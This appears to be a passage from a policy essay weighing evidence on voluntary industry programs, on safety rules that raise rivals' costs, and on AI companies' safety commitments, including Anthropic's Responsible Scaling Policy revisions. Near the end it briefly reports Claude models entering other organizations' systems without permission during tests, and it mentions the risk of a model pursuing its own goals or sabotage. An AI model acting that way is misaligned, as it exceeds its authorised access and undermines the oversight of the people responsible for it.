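Outsiders can use a numerical target to check whether pollution fell, but not whether a company has made a lasting change. Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death?*, followed about 20,000 plants until 2013, 18 years after the program closed. In their main model, a difference-in-differences comparison with the years before the program, they estimated that toxicity-weighted releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 25% in 1991–95, 33% in 1996–2004 and 28% in 2005–13.

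All three figures have the same starting point, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. They show a gap that opened during the program and then stayed about the same size, although the study's abstract describes the later figures as additional cuts.

Their instrumental-variable estimates are far larger, at 66% during the program and more than 90% afterward. The instrument was whether a plant's owner was among the first 600 companies invited, which works only if the EPA didn't choose those companies for their pollution. Hoang and colleagues say that it chose them from a *Fortune* ranking of top companies. Innes and Sam say that it chose the companies with the largest releases, as do Vidovic and Khanna. If they are right, the 90% figure is unreliable. Another version of the model, which lets each year's releases depend on the previous year's, gives much weaker effects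 but fails a test of its own instruments.

The results for chemicals outside the program are another reason for caution. In the main model, participants' releases of these chemicals were 10% lower during the program and 58% lower in 2005–13. Hoang and colleagues think that companies applied what they had learned more widely, which could well explain the 10%. But it doesn't easily explain why the effect kept growing for years and ended up twice as large as the effect on the targeted chemicals. Participants' releases were probably lower for other reasons too, such as companies closing old plants or moving production abroad.

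Still, a short program could plausibly have lasting effects. Sam, Innes and Khanna found that joining 33/50 encouraged companies to adopt a management system called Total Quality Environmental Management, which reduced their releases. Hoang and colleagues found that participating plants took an average of 0.6 more steps to avoid creating pollution, such as preventing leaks or changing raw materials, during the program, but this difference shrank in later years.

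### ISO 14001 and the value of a certificate

ISO 14001 comes from the International Organization for Standardization and applies to almost any kind of business. A company must set environmental objectives, assign responsibility for them, train its staff and audit itself. An outside auditor then certifies that it has done so. The company chooses its own objectives, so ISO 14001 is a process standard, like the codes of Responsible Care.

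*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after adjustments for past records and selection. A companion study of nearly 3,700 facilities (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that certified facilities also complied better with the law than they would have without the program.

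*Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* (Toffel, 2006) found that ISO 14001 attracted facilities that were already cleaner than average, and that these facilities improved further after adopting it. But the size and significance of the results varied substantially with the comparison group and the measure of pollution.

King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, distinguished between running an environmental management system privately and paying an auditor to certify it publicly. Most studies had combined the two. They argue that companies seek certification mainly to reassure buyers who can't easily check for themselves, such as those in other countries. According to Vidovic and colleagues' summary of the results, certification was a sign to outsiders that a company was making an effort, but it wasn't associated with lower emissions.

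These findings can all be true. Suppose plants with no management system cut their pollution by 2% a year, while plants with one cut it by 5% whether or not they are certified. Certified plants will then do better than the average uncertified plant, as Potoski and Prakash found, but no better than uncertified plants that have a system. The certificate could still deserve some credit if companies installed the system to earn it. To find out, researchers would need to know when and why each plant set up its system.

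The chemical association modeled its Responsible Care audits on ISO 14001's, but they had no detectable effect on emissions. One likely reason the results differ from ISO 14001's is that the association made its audits compulsory, whereas companies choose to seek ISO 14001 certification. Companies that volunteer for an audit may already have decided to reduce their emissions.

### Sustainable Slopes

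The National Ski Areas Association launched Sustainable Slopes in 2000. Ski areas that joined endorsed a charter of environmental principles on matters such as water, energy, wildlife and the design of new runs. The program relied on ski areas to assess themselves, with no performance standard, outside audits or penalties.

In 2004, Rivera and de Leon compared ski areas in the western United States that had joined a voluntary environmental program with those that hadn't, using environmental grades from a coalition of campaign groups. Participants had lower grades, even though they faced more pressure from federal and state agencies. In 2006, Rivera, de Leon and Koerber looked at the program's first five years and found that participants did no better than non-participants overall, or on pollution, wildlife or managing expansion. They did better only on conserving natural resources, possibly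 because saving water and energy also saves money.

The groups that awarded the grades were campaigning against ski resort expansion and may have marked expanding resorts harshly. Both studies also measured association, so they can't establish that joining made a ski area worse. But they provide no sign that a charter without checks improved the industry's overall record.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

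American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies spends about two weeks at a plant, watching operators work and reading their procedures. INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1 to 5.

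The public doesn't see the grades, but other chief executives do, at an annual meeting. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees explains that companies put up with this because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every reactor in the country.

Peer pressure was not always enough without the government's help. INPO had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then pressed the owner's board to change the leadership, and the company's top executives left.

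The industry's safety record has improved considerably since 1979. The average reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and fewer than one by 2000, and no American reactor has had another meltdown. Researchers don't know how much of this INPO caused, because every operator joined and there are no non-members for comparison. Other factors may also have contributed, since the regulator introduced many new rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and owners earned more from plants that ran without interruption.

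Researchers with access to INPO's grades could, for example, check whether plants that narrowly received a poor grade improved faster than plants that narrowly avoided one. Outsiders can't run this test because INPO keeps the grades confidential so that people speak frankly to inspectors.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is an appealing but imperfect model for frontier AI. Like nuclear power, frontier AI is a small industry in which one company's disaster could hurt all the others. But when INPO began, most electricity companies were regional monopolies, so they could show a neighbor how to run a reactor more safely without losing customers. An AI lab that let its competitors' engineers watch it work could lose part of its moat.

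### Which designs did better

| Program | Outcome standard | Outside audit | Penalty | Regulatory threat | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | Yes, but only a national target | No, but the law required public data | None | Moderate | Disputed, from no effect to a cut of almost half |
| ISO 14001 | No | Yes | Loss of certificate | Weak | Certified sites usually cleaner; the certificate's own effect is disputed |
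| Sustainable Slopes | No | No | None | Moderate | No better overall |
| INPO | Partly, since inspectors judge performance | Inspection by peers | Poor grade, higher premiums, pressure from other executives | Strong | Large industry-wide improvement; INPO's share unknown |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | No | No, apart from optional peer review | Expulsion, never used | Strong at first | No fall in pollution; perhaps fewer accidents |
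| Responsible Care from 2005 | No | Yes | Loss of certificate and membership | Law already covered most practices | No detectable change in emissions; too few accidents to tell |
| FSC | Partly, such as its ban on converting natural forest | Yes | Loss of certificate | Varies by country | Less clearing in Chile; mixed results in the tropics |

The table covers only six programs, while four yes-or-no features allow 16 designs, so every pattern in it rests on a handful of cases. The clearest pattern, from Sustainable Slopes and the early years of Responsible Care, is that a pledge with no outside check achieves little. The 33/50 program may be an exception. Public data can't be the only reason for the difference, because Responsible Care's members reported to the same database. The 33/50 program added a short list of chemicals, a numerical target and a deadline.

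The case for outcome standards depends on 33/50, whose effect researchers dispute, and on FSC's ban on conversion in Chile. The evidence on audits conflicts. The most direct comparison comes from Responsible Care, which ran both with and without audits, and its emissions results are discouraging. A review of certification for goods and services, *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification*, found only 14 studies with credible methods, six of which detected a benefit. Only INPO combines serious penalties with regular inspections, so the evidence that such penalties work comes from one industry with no comparison group.

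*When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) pooled 103 studies and found that programs with more rigorous internal governance did more to improve their members' environmental performance. But the studies cover only 23 programs, and pooling them doesn't remove the selection problems in each study.

In *Motivating Without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash (2016) conclude that the most effective voluntary programs depend on pressure from communities and the threat of regulation. The usual studies can easily miss the effect of this threat because it also applies to companies that don't join.

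Coglianese and Nash also observe that most studies that detect an effect find a small one. An earlier review of several programs, including 33/50, in the magazine Resources (2007) found no convincing evidence of dramatic improvements, and concluded that voluntary programs are hard to recommend where there is a clear desire for major changes in behavior.

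## Evidence on who gained and whose costs rose

Most studies of voluntary programs measure pollution, accidents or deforestation. Few also measure the effects on members' competitors, so the evidence on moats has to come from share prices, the cost of getting a certificate, and case studies of companies that gained, or tried to gain, from a safety rule.

### Share prices after chemical accidents

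If Responsible Care was a moat, it should have benefited its members but not the chemical companies outside it. Share prices are a way to check this, because they reflect what investors expect a company to earn.

An event study estimates how far a piece of news moved a share price. The researcher first works out how the share normally moves with the stock market, using roughly the previous year of trading:

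expected return = *a* + *b* × market return

Here *a* is the share's usual drift and *b* is its sensitivity to the market. Suppose *a* is zero, *b* is 1.2, and the market falls 1% in the five days after an accident. The share should fall 1.2%. If it falls 2.3%, the extra 1.1% is the "abnormal return", and the researcher attributes it to the accident. That is reasonable only if no other important news came out in those five days. Accidents suit this method because companies don't choose when they happen.

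Barnett and King applied this method to 735 companies with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. They collected 92 accidents from newspaper reports that killed or injured someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. The company that had the accident lost about 1% of its value on average. Other companies in the same line of business lost about 0.3% after an average accident before Bhopal, and about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care. From 1990 onward, their loss was negligible.

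The improvement came mainly from accidents at member companies. Before the program, an accident at a member of the trade association lowered other companies' share prices by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member did. That difference disappeared once the program began. But members didn't benefit more than non-members. When another company had an accident, members' shares did no better than non-members', and if anything slightly worse.

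In *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, Lenox (2006) reached a similar conclusion from ten years of data on the chemical industry. Lenox compared whether the Responsible Care program survived because members got something outsiders didn't or because they were maintaining something useful to the whole industry. The data fitted the second explanation. Outsiders shared in the gains without doing the work, so on this evidence the program was a shared benefit rather than a moat.

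Barnett and King think the program worked by changing how people reacted to accidents. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant reported being less afraid of it but still expected accidents. Their explanation fits King and Lenox's suggestion that the program changed opinions more than emissions, but it remains a guess because Barnett and King didn't measure how much any company communicated with its neighbors.

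The share-price results are also weaker than a sample of 735 companies might suggest. Only 4% of the price movements came from before Bhopal and 17% from the years between Bhopal and the program, so the figures for both periods depend on few accidents. The margins of error also seem to treat all 30,751 price movements as independent, although they followed only 92 accidents and chemical shares tend to move together. Other things also changed around 1990, including public access to data on toxic releases. Barnett and King's best answer to this is a comparison of accidents within the same year, which still found that accidents at member companies did less damage to other companies than before the program.

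Large companies may have kept paying for something their competitors got free because they had a stake in the industry's reputation. Another possible explanation is that the program did give them a moat. Chemical companies sell much of their output to one another, so a large member could press its suppliers to join, but Barnett and King found only anecdotes about this. Lenox's 2003 paper mentions a more aggressive proposal, in which the government would relax antitrust law so that members could charge non-members more for chemicals, directly raising rivals' costs. Non-members' costs may have risen anyway as the law came to require most of what the program asked for, but share prices after accidents can't be used to tell whether they did.

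### What a forest certificate costs

Forest certification has a clearer effect on costs, and large owners pay less per hectare. *Costs and Benefits of Forest Certification in the Americas* (Cubbage, Moore and colleagues, 2009) surveyed certified owners in North and South America. Typical costs ranged from $6.45 to $39.31 per hectare a year for forests under 4,000 hectares, and from $0.07 to $0.49 for those over 400,000. The lowest cost for small forests was about 13 times the highest for large ones.

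Much of this gap comes from fixed costs. An auditor has to travel to the forest, read the management plan and write a report whether the forest is large or small. If the audit costs $10,000, it adds $10 per hectare to a forest of 1,000 hectares and 2 cents per hectare to one of 500,000.

A higher price for certified wood could make up the difference, but owners can't count on one. In *Do certified tropical logs fetch a market premium?* (2007), Kollert and Lagan found that certified logs of the best hardwoods in Sabah, Malaysia, sold for 27% to 56% more than uncertified ones, and lower-quality certified logs for 2% to 30% more. These figures come from a single certified forest that sold valuable tropical timber, some of it to exporters with environmentally minded customers. An owner who sells ordinary pine for pulp has much less reason to expect a premium.

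These costs might have pushed small owners out of part of the market if FSC had been the only label buyers accepted, but the timber industry set up competing labels. The American paper and timber association launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in 1994. PEFC, which recognizes national labels that meet its requirements, followed in 1999. Many of the European associations behind it represented families with small holdings. By 2019 PEFC covered more than 300 million hectares, well ahead of FSC. FSC also addressed the cost problem by letting small owners share a group certificate and simplifying their audits.

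This looks like economies of scale, with little sign of deliberate exclusion. Environmental groups did more to create FSC than large timber companies did, and the small owners' associations built an alternative that many buyers accepted. Showing exclusion would require evidence that small owners lost sales because they had no certificate, preferably after a large competitor had persuaded buyers to insist on one. Competition between the labels may also have done harm. In Chile, the industry's label had no significant effect on the clearing of natural forest, while FSC's did. A cheaper label keeps small owners in the market, but it also helps a large company that wants a certificate without changing much.

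### DuPont and the end of CFCs

Binding rules can shift costs onto competitors more forcefully than a label can. The best-known examples may not be typical, because people usually write about a company's support for regulation when it looks suspicious. They can show how a company gains from a safety rule, but not how often companies gain this way.

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research found a significant threat, but meanwhile lobbied against regulation.

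The first move away from CFCs hurt DuPont. American consumer companies began to drop CFCs from their spray cans in 1975, and federal restrictions followed. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) explain in *There's Money in the Air* that this left American producers with more factories than they needed, and that CFC prices didn't rise faster than inflation for over a decade. DuPont spent some $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner (2005) in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. It then withdrew the funding because customers wouldn't pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal, and because new forecasts of ozone loss were less alarming.

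In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and that September the company endorsed international limits. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut production by half. In March 1988, within a week of a scientific report that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments added a complete phase-out by 2000 to the treaty.

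DuPont had commercial reasons to want a ban on CFCs. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs, and few companies had the skill and money to make them. A hypothetical company that sells 100 tons of an old chemical at a profit of $50 a ton earns $5,000. If a ban lets it sell 30 tons of a substitute at a profit of $1,000 a ton, it earns $30,000. Without the ban, nobody would buy the substitute. Refrigerator makers did little to oppose the ban because the gas was a tiny part of a refrigerator's price.

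Large CFC producers gained while small ones lost, especially those in developing countries. Falkner reports that DuPont spent over $45 million searching for alternatives in 1989 alone. Developing countries wanted access to the new technology, but the 1990 agreement didn't force companies to license it. Thirteen of the big producers did share safety testing, through joint programs that examined whether the substitutes were toxic or bad for the environment, but they competed fiercely to manufacture them.

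The moat protected DuPont less than it had hoped. Electronics companies that had been buying its most profitable CFC to clean circuit boards switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so the boards didn't need cleaning. In 1990 Congress taxed windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and restricted some substitutes, which also damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the profits DuPont expected but don't report what it eventually earned, so the size of its gain is uncertain.

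There is much less doubt that the harm fell. CFC production collapsed, and the business school INSEAD (2026) credits DuPont's decision with helping the ozone layer to heal. This is probably the clearest example of a rule that both reduced a serious danger and raised rivals' costs.

DuPont's managers gave a different account of their motives. One told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week before the 1988 announcement. That may be true, but the company had already committed itself to substitutes in 1986, as Maxwell and Briscoe point out. Fear of a stricter American law was a third motive. European producers had gone on selling CFCs for spray cans when DuPont couldn't, and a treaty would at least bind them too. The ozone hole made the science more worrying, a domestic law more likely and the substitutes more valuable at the same time, so we can't use the timing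 of DuPont's change of mind to tell these explanations apart.

People also disagree about whether DuPont already had substitutes. Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont patented a way of making the leading one in 1980, and argues that this opportunity made regulation easier to support. The ozone-policy scholar Edward Parson, in a reply published by Grist (2011), called the idea that substitutes were ready a myth. Chemists had quickly identified a couple of dozen candidates, but a candidate needs much more work before it becomes a product. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) found that the treaty itself increased research on alternatives. An earlier version put the increase at 400% for patents and 500% for scientific articles, relative to a comparison group.

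These accounts are reasonably consistent. DuPont knew which chemicals looked promising and had good reason to think it would produce them before its competitors, but it still had to develop them. Its advantage was in research, and the rule made that research worth funding. Rejecting the treaty because DuPont stood to gain would have been a bad mistake.

### Pesticide makers and their own older products

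A company that knows more about a product's dangers than the regulator does can choose when to reveal them. Perlman (2019), in *For Safety or Profit?*, argues that pesticide makers reveal them when a patent runs out. Other companies can then sell cheap generic copies, so the original maker gains if the regulator restricts the old product and farmers have to buy the maker's newer, patented one.

Perlman's study covered American limits on pesticide residues in food from 1996 to 2015. Princeton University's summary, *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019), reports that companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes in these limits, even after accounting for each pesticide's main safety characteristics. Companies also petitioned for stricter limits on their own less profitable products. Farm groups did not tend to do this, which makes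 it less likely that those products had become obsolete.

Companies can keep out competitors by withholding safety evidence as well as by disclosing it. If the rules treat missing evidence as a sign of danger, a company can get an old product removed from the market by declining to pay for new safety studies. Generic makers then have to fund the studies themselves or lose the product. Perlman found that innovative companies had lobbied for regulatory institutions that made it easier to eliminate generic competition systematically in this way.

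Perlman opens with Syngenta, which sued the EPA in 2002 for failing to ban a weedkiller that Syngenta itself had developed. *Syngenta Crop v. US Enviro. Protect., et al* (2011), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, gives a more complicated account. The weedkiller, metolachlor, had been on the market since 1976, and in 1995 the EPA concluded that most of its uses posed no unreasonable risk. In 1996 Syngenta applied to sell S-metolachlor, a version containing mostly the active form of the molecule. Syngenta said it killed weeds just as well at about 62.5% of the dose. The EPA approved it in 1997 as a lower-risk product.

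Syngenta then asked the EPA to cancel its registration for the old version. Before the agency did, three generic makers applied to sell copies, and Syngenta petitioned against all of them. In SeedQuest's *Syngenta sues US Environmental Protection Agency over proposed metolachlor registration* (2002), Syngenta said it sued to stop an unlawful registration. The EPA approved the generics anyway and offered to let Syngenta keep selling the old version too. Syngenta declined, and in 2011 the court ruled against it.

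Syngenta tried to use a safety argument to exclude its competitors and failed. The argument had some merit. If the new version works at 62.5% of the old dose, farmers can use less of it, and less ends up in soil and water. One of the generic makers advertised that its metolachlor controlled weeds equally well, and Syngenta also sued over that claim, according to SeedQuest. The EPA had found that neither Syngenta nor the first generic applicant supplied enough information to compare the two products' risks. A smaller dose is good evidence of less exposure, but nobody in this dispute measured harm to people or wildlife.

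Syngenta may also have held off generics in ways that didn't involve safety. Federal and state authorities allege that it paid distributors to keep their purchases of generic pesticides very low, and that this preserved its power in the market for metolachlor, among other products (NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, summarizes the complaint). Syngenta disputes the allegations, and Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Syngenta Crop Protection AG et al* lists the case as still active in April 2026. If the authorities are right, regulation only partly explains Syngenta's position in the metolachlor market.

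Pharmaceuticals offer a rare chance to count the cases in which companies didn't use the strategy. *Rebecca Perlman, Regulating Risk* (Winslett, 2024), a review of Perlman's later book, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had received about 200 requests since 2000 to decide whether a drug had left the market for reasons of safety or effectiveness. In nine of them a company behaved as the theory predicts, and in three of those nine the company got what it wanted. Winslett suggests that the number is low partly because a drug company may not want to advertise that it sold something dangerous for years.

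The pesticide evidence is broader and fairly strong on how companies behave, but weaker on whether the stricter limits were justified. Older pesticides may be worse in ways that the main safety measures miss, and scientists have had longer to find their faults. Winslett mainly criticizes Perlman for not testing rival explanations directly enough.

### Toy testing after Mattel's recalls

In 2007 the American toy company Mattel recalled more than two million toys because their paint contained too much lead. Congress responded in August 2008 with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act. The act lowered the legal limits for lead, restricted certain plastic softeners, and required makers of children's products to have them tested by an approved laboratory.

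The law let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if the Consumer Product Safety Commission was satisfied that managers couldn't influence the results. In 2009 the commission approved several laboratories owned by Mattel, whose recalls had helped bring about the law. Small toymakers had to pay outside laboratories and spread the cost over far fewer toys. Mattel was therefore among the companies best placed to comply.

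This is thin evidence of a moat. The difference in cost per toy is real, but it doesn't show that Mattel gained sales or that toy prices rose by more than Mattel's own costs, which is roughly what it would need to profit. Congress would also probably have acted whatever Mattel wanted, since the House passed the law by 424 votes to 1 after a year of alarming news about toys. The disadvantage to small firms shrank as the commission postponed some of the testing and Congress, in 2011, relaxed the requirements for companies with small revenues and short production runs.

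Toys did seem to get safer. By the commission's count, toy recalls fell from 172 in the 2008 fiscal year to 34 in 2011. But recalls depend on how hard inspectors look as well as on how many toys are dangerous, and the 2008 total was unusually high because scrutiny was intense. Retailers and manufacturers had also begun testing more before the law took effect, so some of the fall would have happened without it.

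### Market concentration after the EU's data protection law

There are better measurements of competition under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the European Union in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for handling personal data. A website can be liable for what its suppliers, including the firms that place its advertisements or count its visitors, do with visitors' data. Dropping a little-known supplier is an easy way to reduce that risk.

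*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the suppliers of more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17% on a standard index, the sum of firms' squared market shares. Facebook and Google accounted for much of the increase.

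A company's market share can rise even as it loses customers. Suppose Google supplies 80 websites and a small competitor supplies 40, giving Google 67% of the market. If the law leads two websites to drop Google and ten to drop the competitor, Google's share rises to 72%. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, found much the same pattern in a larger set of websites, where every supplier lost business but Google lost relatively less.

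Google didn't design the advantage it gained from the GDPR. Large technology companies had lobbied to soften the law, and French regulators fined Google €50 million under it in January 2019. A company can benefit from a rule it opposed, as well as from one it came to support, as DuPont did.

The effect was also mostly temporary. Johnson and colleagues found that the number of suppliers and market concentration had returned to about their earlier levels by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, where regulators were paying the most attention. Websites may have panicked and cut suppliers, then relaxed when regulators issued few fines. The original change happened too fast to attribute easily to a general trend toward Google, but because of the rebound, the overall figure of 17% reflects a temporary shock rather than a lasting moat.

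The same data also give some indication of privacy, since each supplier a website drops is one fewer company receiving its visitors' data. By that measure, the privacy benefit faded along with the concentration. Aridor, Che and Salz, in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, found that the number of consumers a company serving travel websites could observe fell by about 12.5%. The people who remained were easier to follow over time, partly because some of those who left had previously been deleting their cookies and appearing as new visitors.

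GDPR may have done more lasting harm to newcomers. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Some of the lost apps probably had few users or collected data without good reason, and losing those would have been part of the law's purpose. But some new apps become far more popular than anyone expected, and the drop in launches may have prevented some of those too.

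## What AI companies have done about their safety commitments

French regulators could fine Google because the GDPR is a law, but most of AI companies' safety commitments are not legally binding, and a company can rewrite its own whenever it likes. The record of these commitments goes back only to 2023, and nobody has measured how much harm they prevented. The record better shows what companies did once keeping a promise went against their interests.

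### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. As first written, the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, and included no test for whether a company had kept them.

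In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and three colleagues scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

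The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models, and most of those got full marks anyway |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do |
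| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | All 16 belonged to a suitable forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with the government |
| Testing models by attacking them | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
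| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The study gives two averages for protecting weights because it scores Palantir at 0% in one place and 100% in another. Both averages are low, but companies have a good reason not to publish details of their defenses.

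The scores measure disclosure. A company that publishes nothing about its security gets a zero, however good that security is, and one that publishes a security policy can get full marks even if it ignores the policy. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for helpful steps that their other actions undermined. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

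The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in the same month as the first commitments. Members averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. The forum may have helped, since it publishes advice on putting safety frameworks into practice. But its members are also large AI developers with plenty of staff to write public documents, while some of the other companies hardly develop models. Most members also earned one of the 30 points almost automatically by belonging to the forum, but that explains only about 3 percentage points of the gap.

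Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed that September (69% versus 45%). This is nearly the same comparison as the one between forum members and non-members, because six of the seven early signatories were members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, but one company is too few to separate the effect of signing early from that of membership.

The study can't show that either the commitments or the forum changed anything. All 16 companies signed, so there is no comparison group, and nobody scored them on the same indicators before July 2023. A company may have earned many of its points for things it was already doing. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index comes closer to measuring conduct, but even accurate grades wouldn't show what caused that conduct.

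### How Anthropic's framework changed as its models improved

Safety frameworks are more specific than the White House commitments, so it is easier to see what happens when they start to restrict a company. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model became capable of, for example, helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. If Anthropic couldn't get them ready in time, it had to stop training more powerful models or delay releasing them.

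Anthropic (2026) says its safety framework led it to develop stronger safeguards. To meet the framework's third safety level, it built classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous material on chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the level's safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. Some competitors then introduced similar classifiers. This is probably the best evidence that a safety framework changed what AI companies do, though it comes from the company that wrote the framework. Anthropic still can't tell how dangerous its models would have been without the classifiers, so the evidence doesn't measure harm. The models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results.

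Some requirements became looser as they took effect. In the month Anthropic activated the third level, it amended a footnote about which thieves that level's security had to stop, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but the amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders.

Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company also had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold, but that it was becoming hard to be confident of that. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one. The timing looks bad, but Anthropic had also published a report on the risk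 of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

Version 3.0 also dropped the general commitment to pause. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new wording, under which Anthropic will delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has "a significant lead" over its competitors. The new version made protecting model weights from foreign governments a recommendation for the whole industry instead of something Anthropic would do alone. It also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and cyberattacks.

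Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggest that Anthropic may have left cyberattacks off its list of risks because it thought they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission during tests. None was a catastrophe, but they show how quickly such a list can go out of date.

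### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests of dangerous capabilities had proved too ambiguous to convince other companies or governments that a model had crossed a risk threshold. The US government had become less interested in regulating AI. And some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organization RAND, for example, judged that stopping the most capable government hackers is "currently not possible".

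Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models." If Anthropic stopped and its competitors didn't, it would fall behind and, in its view, lose its ability to do useful safety research. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because admitting it could have forced the company to pause.

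In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models, including some unreleased ones. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as nonbinding. Anthropic will try to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is more effective, provided the cost is similar. In April 2026, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

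Critics objected mainly to the broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on the old policy when they decided whether to support Anthropic. Oliver Habryka recalled Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy would bind the company. He thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company held accountable for making the promise.

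In Anthropic's defense, the promise was never absolute. The first version let the company relax its safeguards in an extreme emergency, and the second, from October 2024, let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund were less troubled than others by the change, partly for this reason and partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. But they think Anthropic failed to correct people who believed the promise was binding.

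They came to see the new version more favorably as they studied it, because a company that wasn't going to keep a promise does better to admit it early, and Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in use. Their main worry about the replacements is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and, in most cases, decides what to redact. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter, director of the AI-testing nonprofit METR, liked the risk reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment seems bad enough to justify stopping.

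Anthropic's pause commitment was a weak signal from the start. It could earn the company trust from 2023 onward, while the main sacrifice would come only when a model became too capable for its safeguards. A careless lab could have made the same promise, gained the same trust and revised the policy later. This doesn't mean Anthropic was careless or insincere, but outsiders had less reason to be impressed than many of them thought.

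The revision also doesn't settle the theoretical dispute about whether one lab's restraint can slow the others. Competitors copied Anthropic's framework, but Anthropic never stopped training under it, so they had no slowdown to respond to. And the escape clause gave them little reason to expect one.

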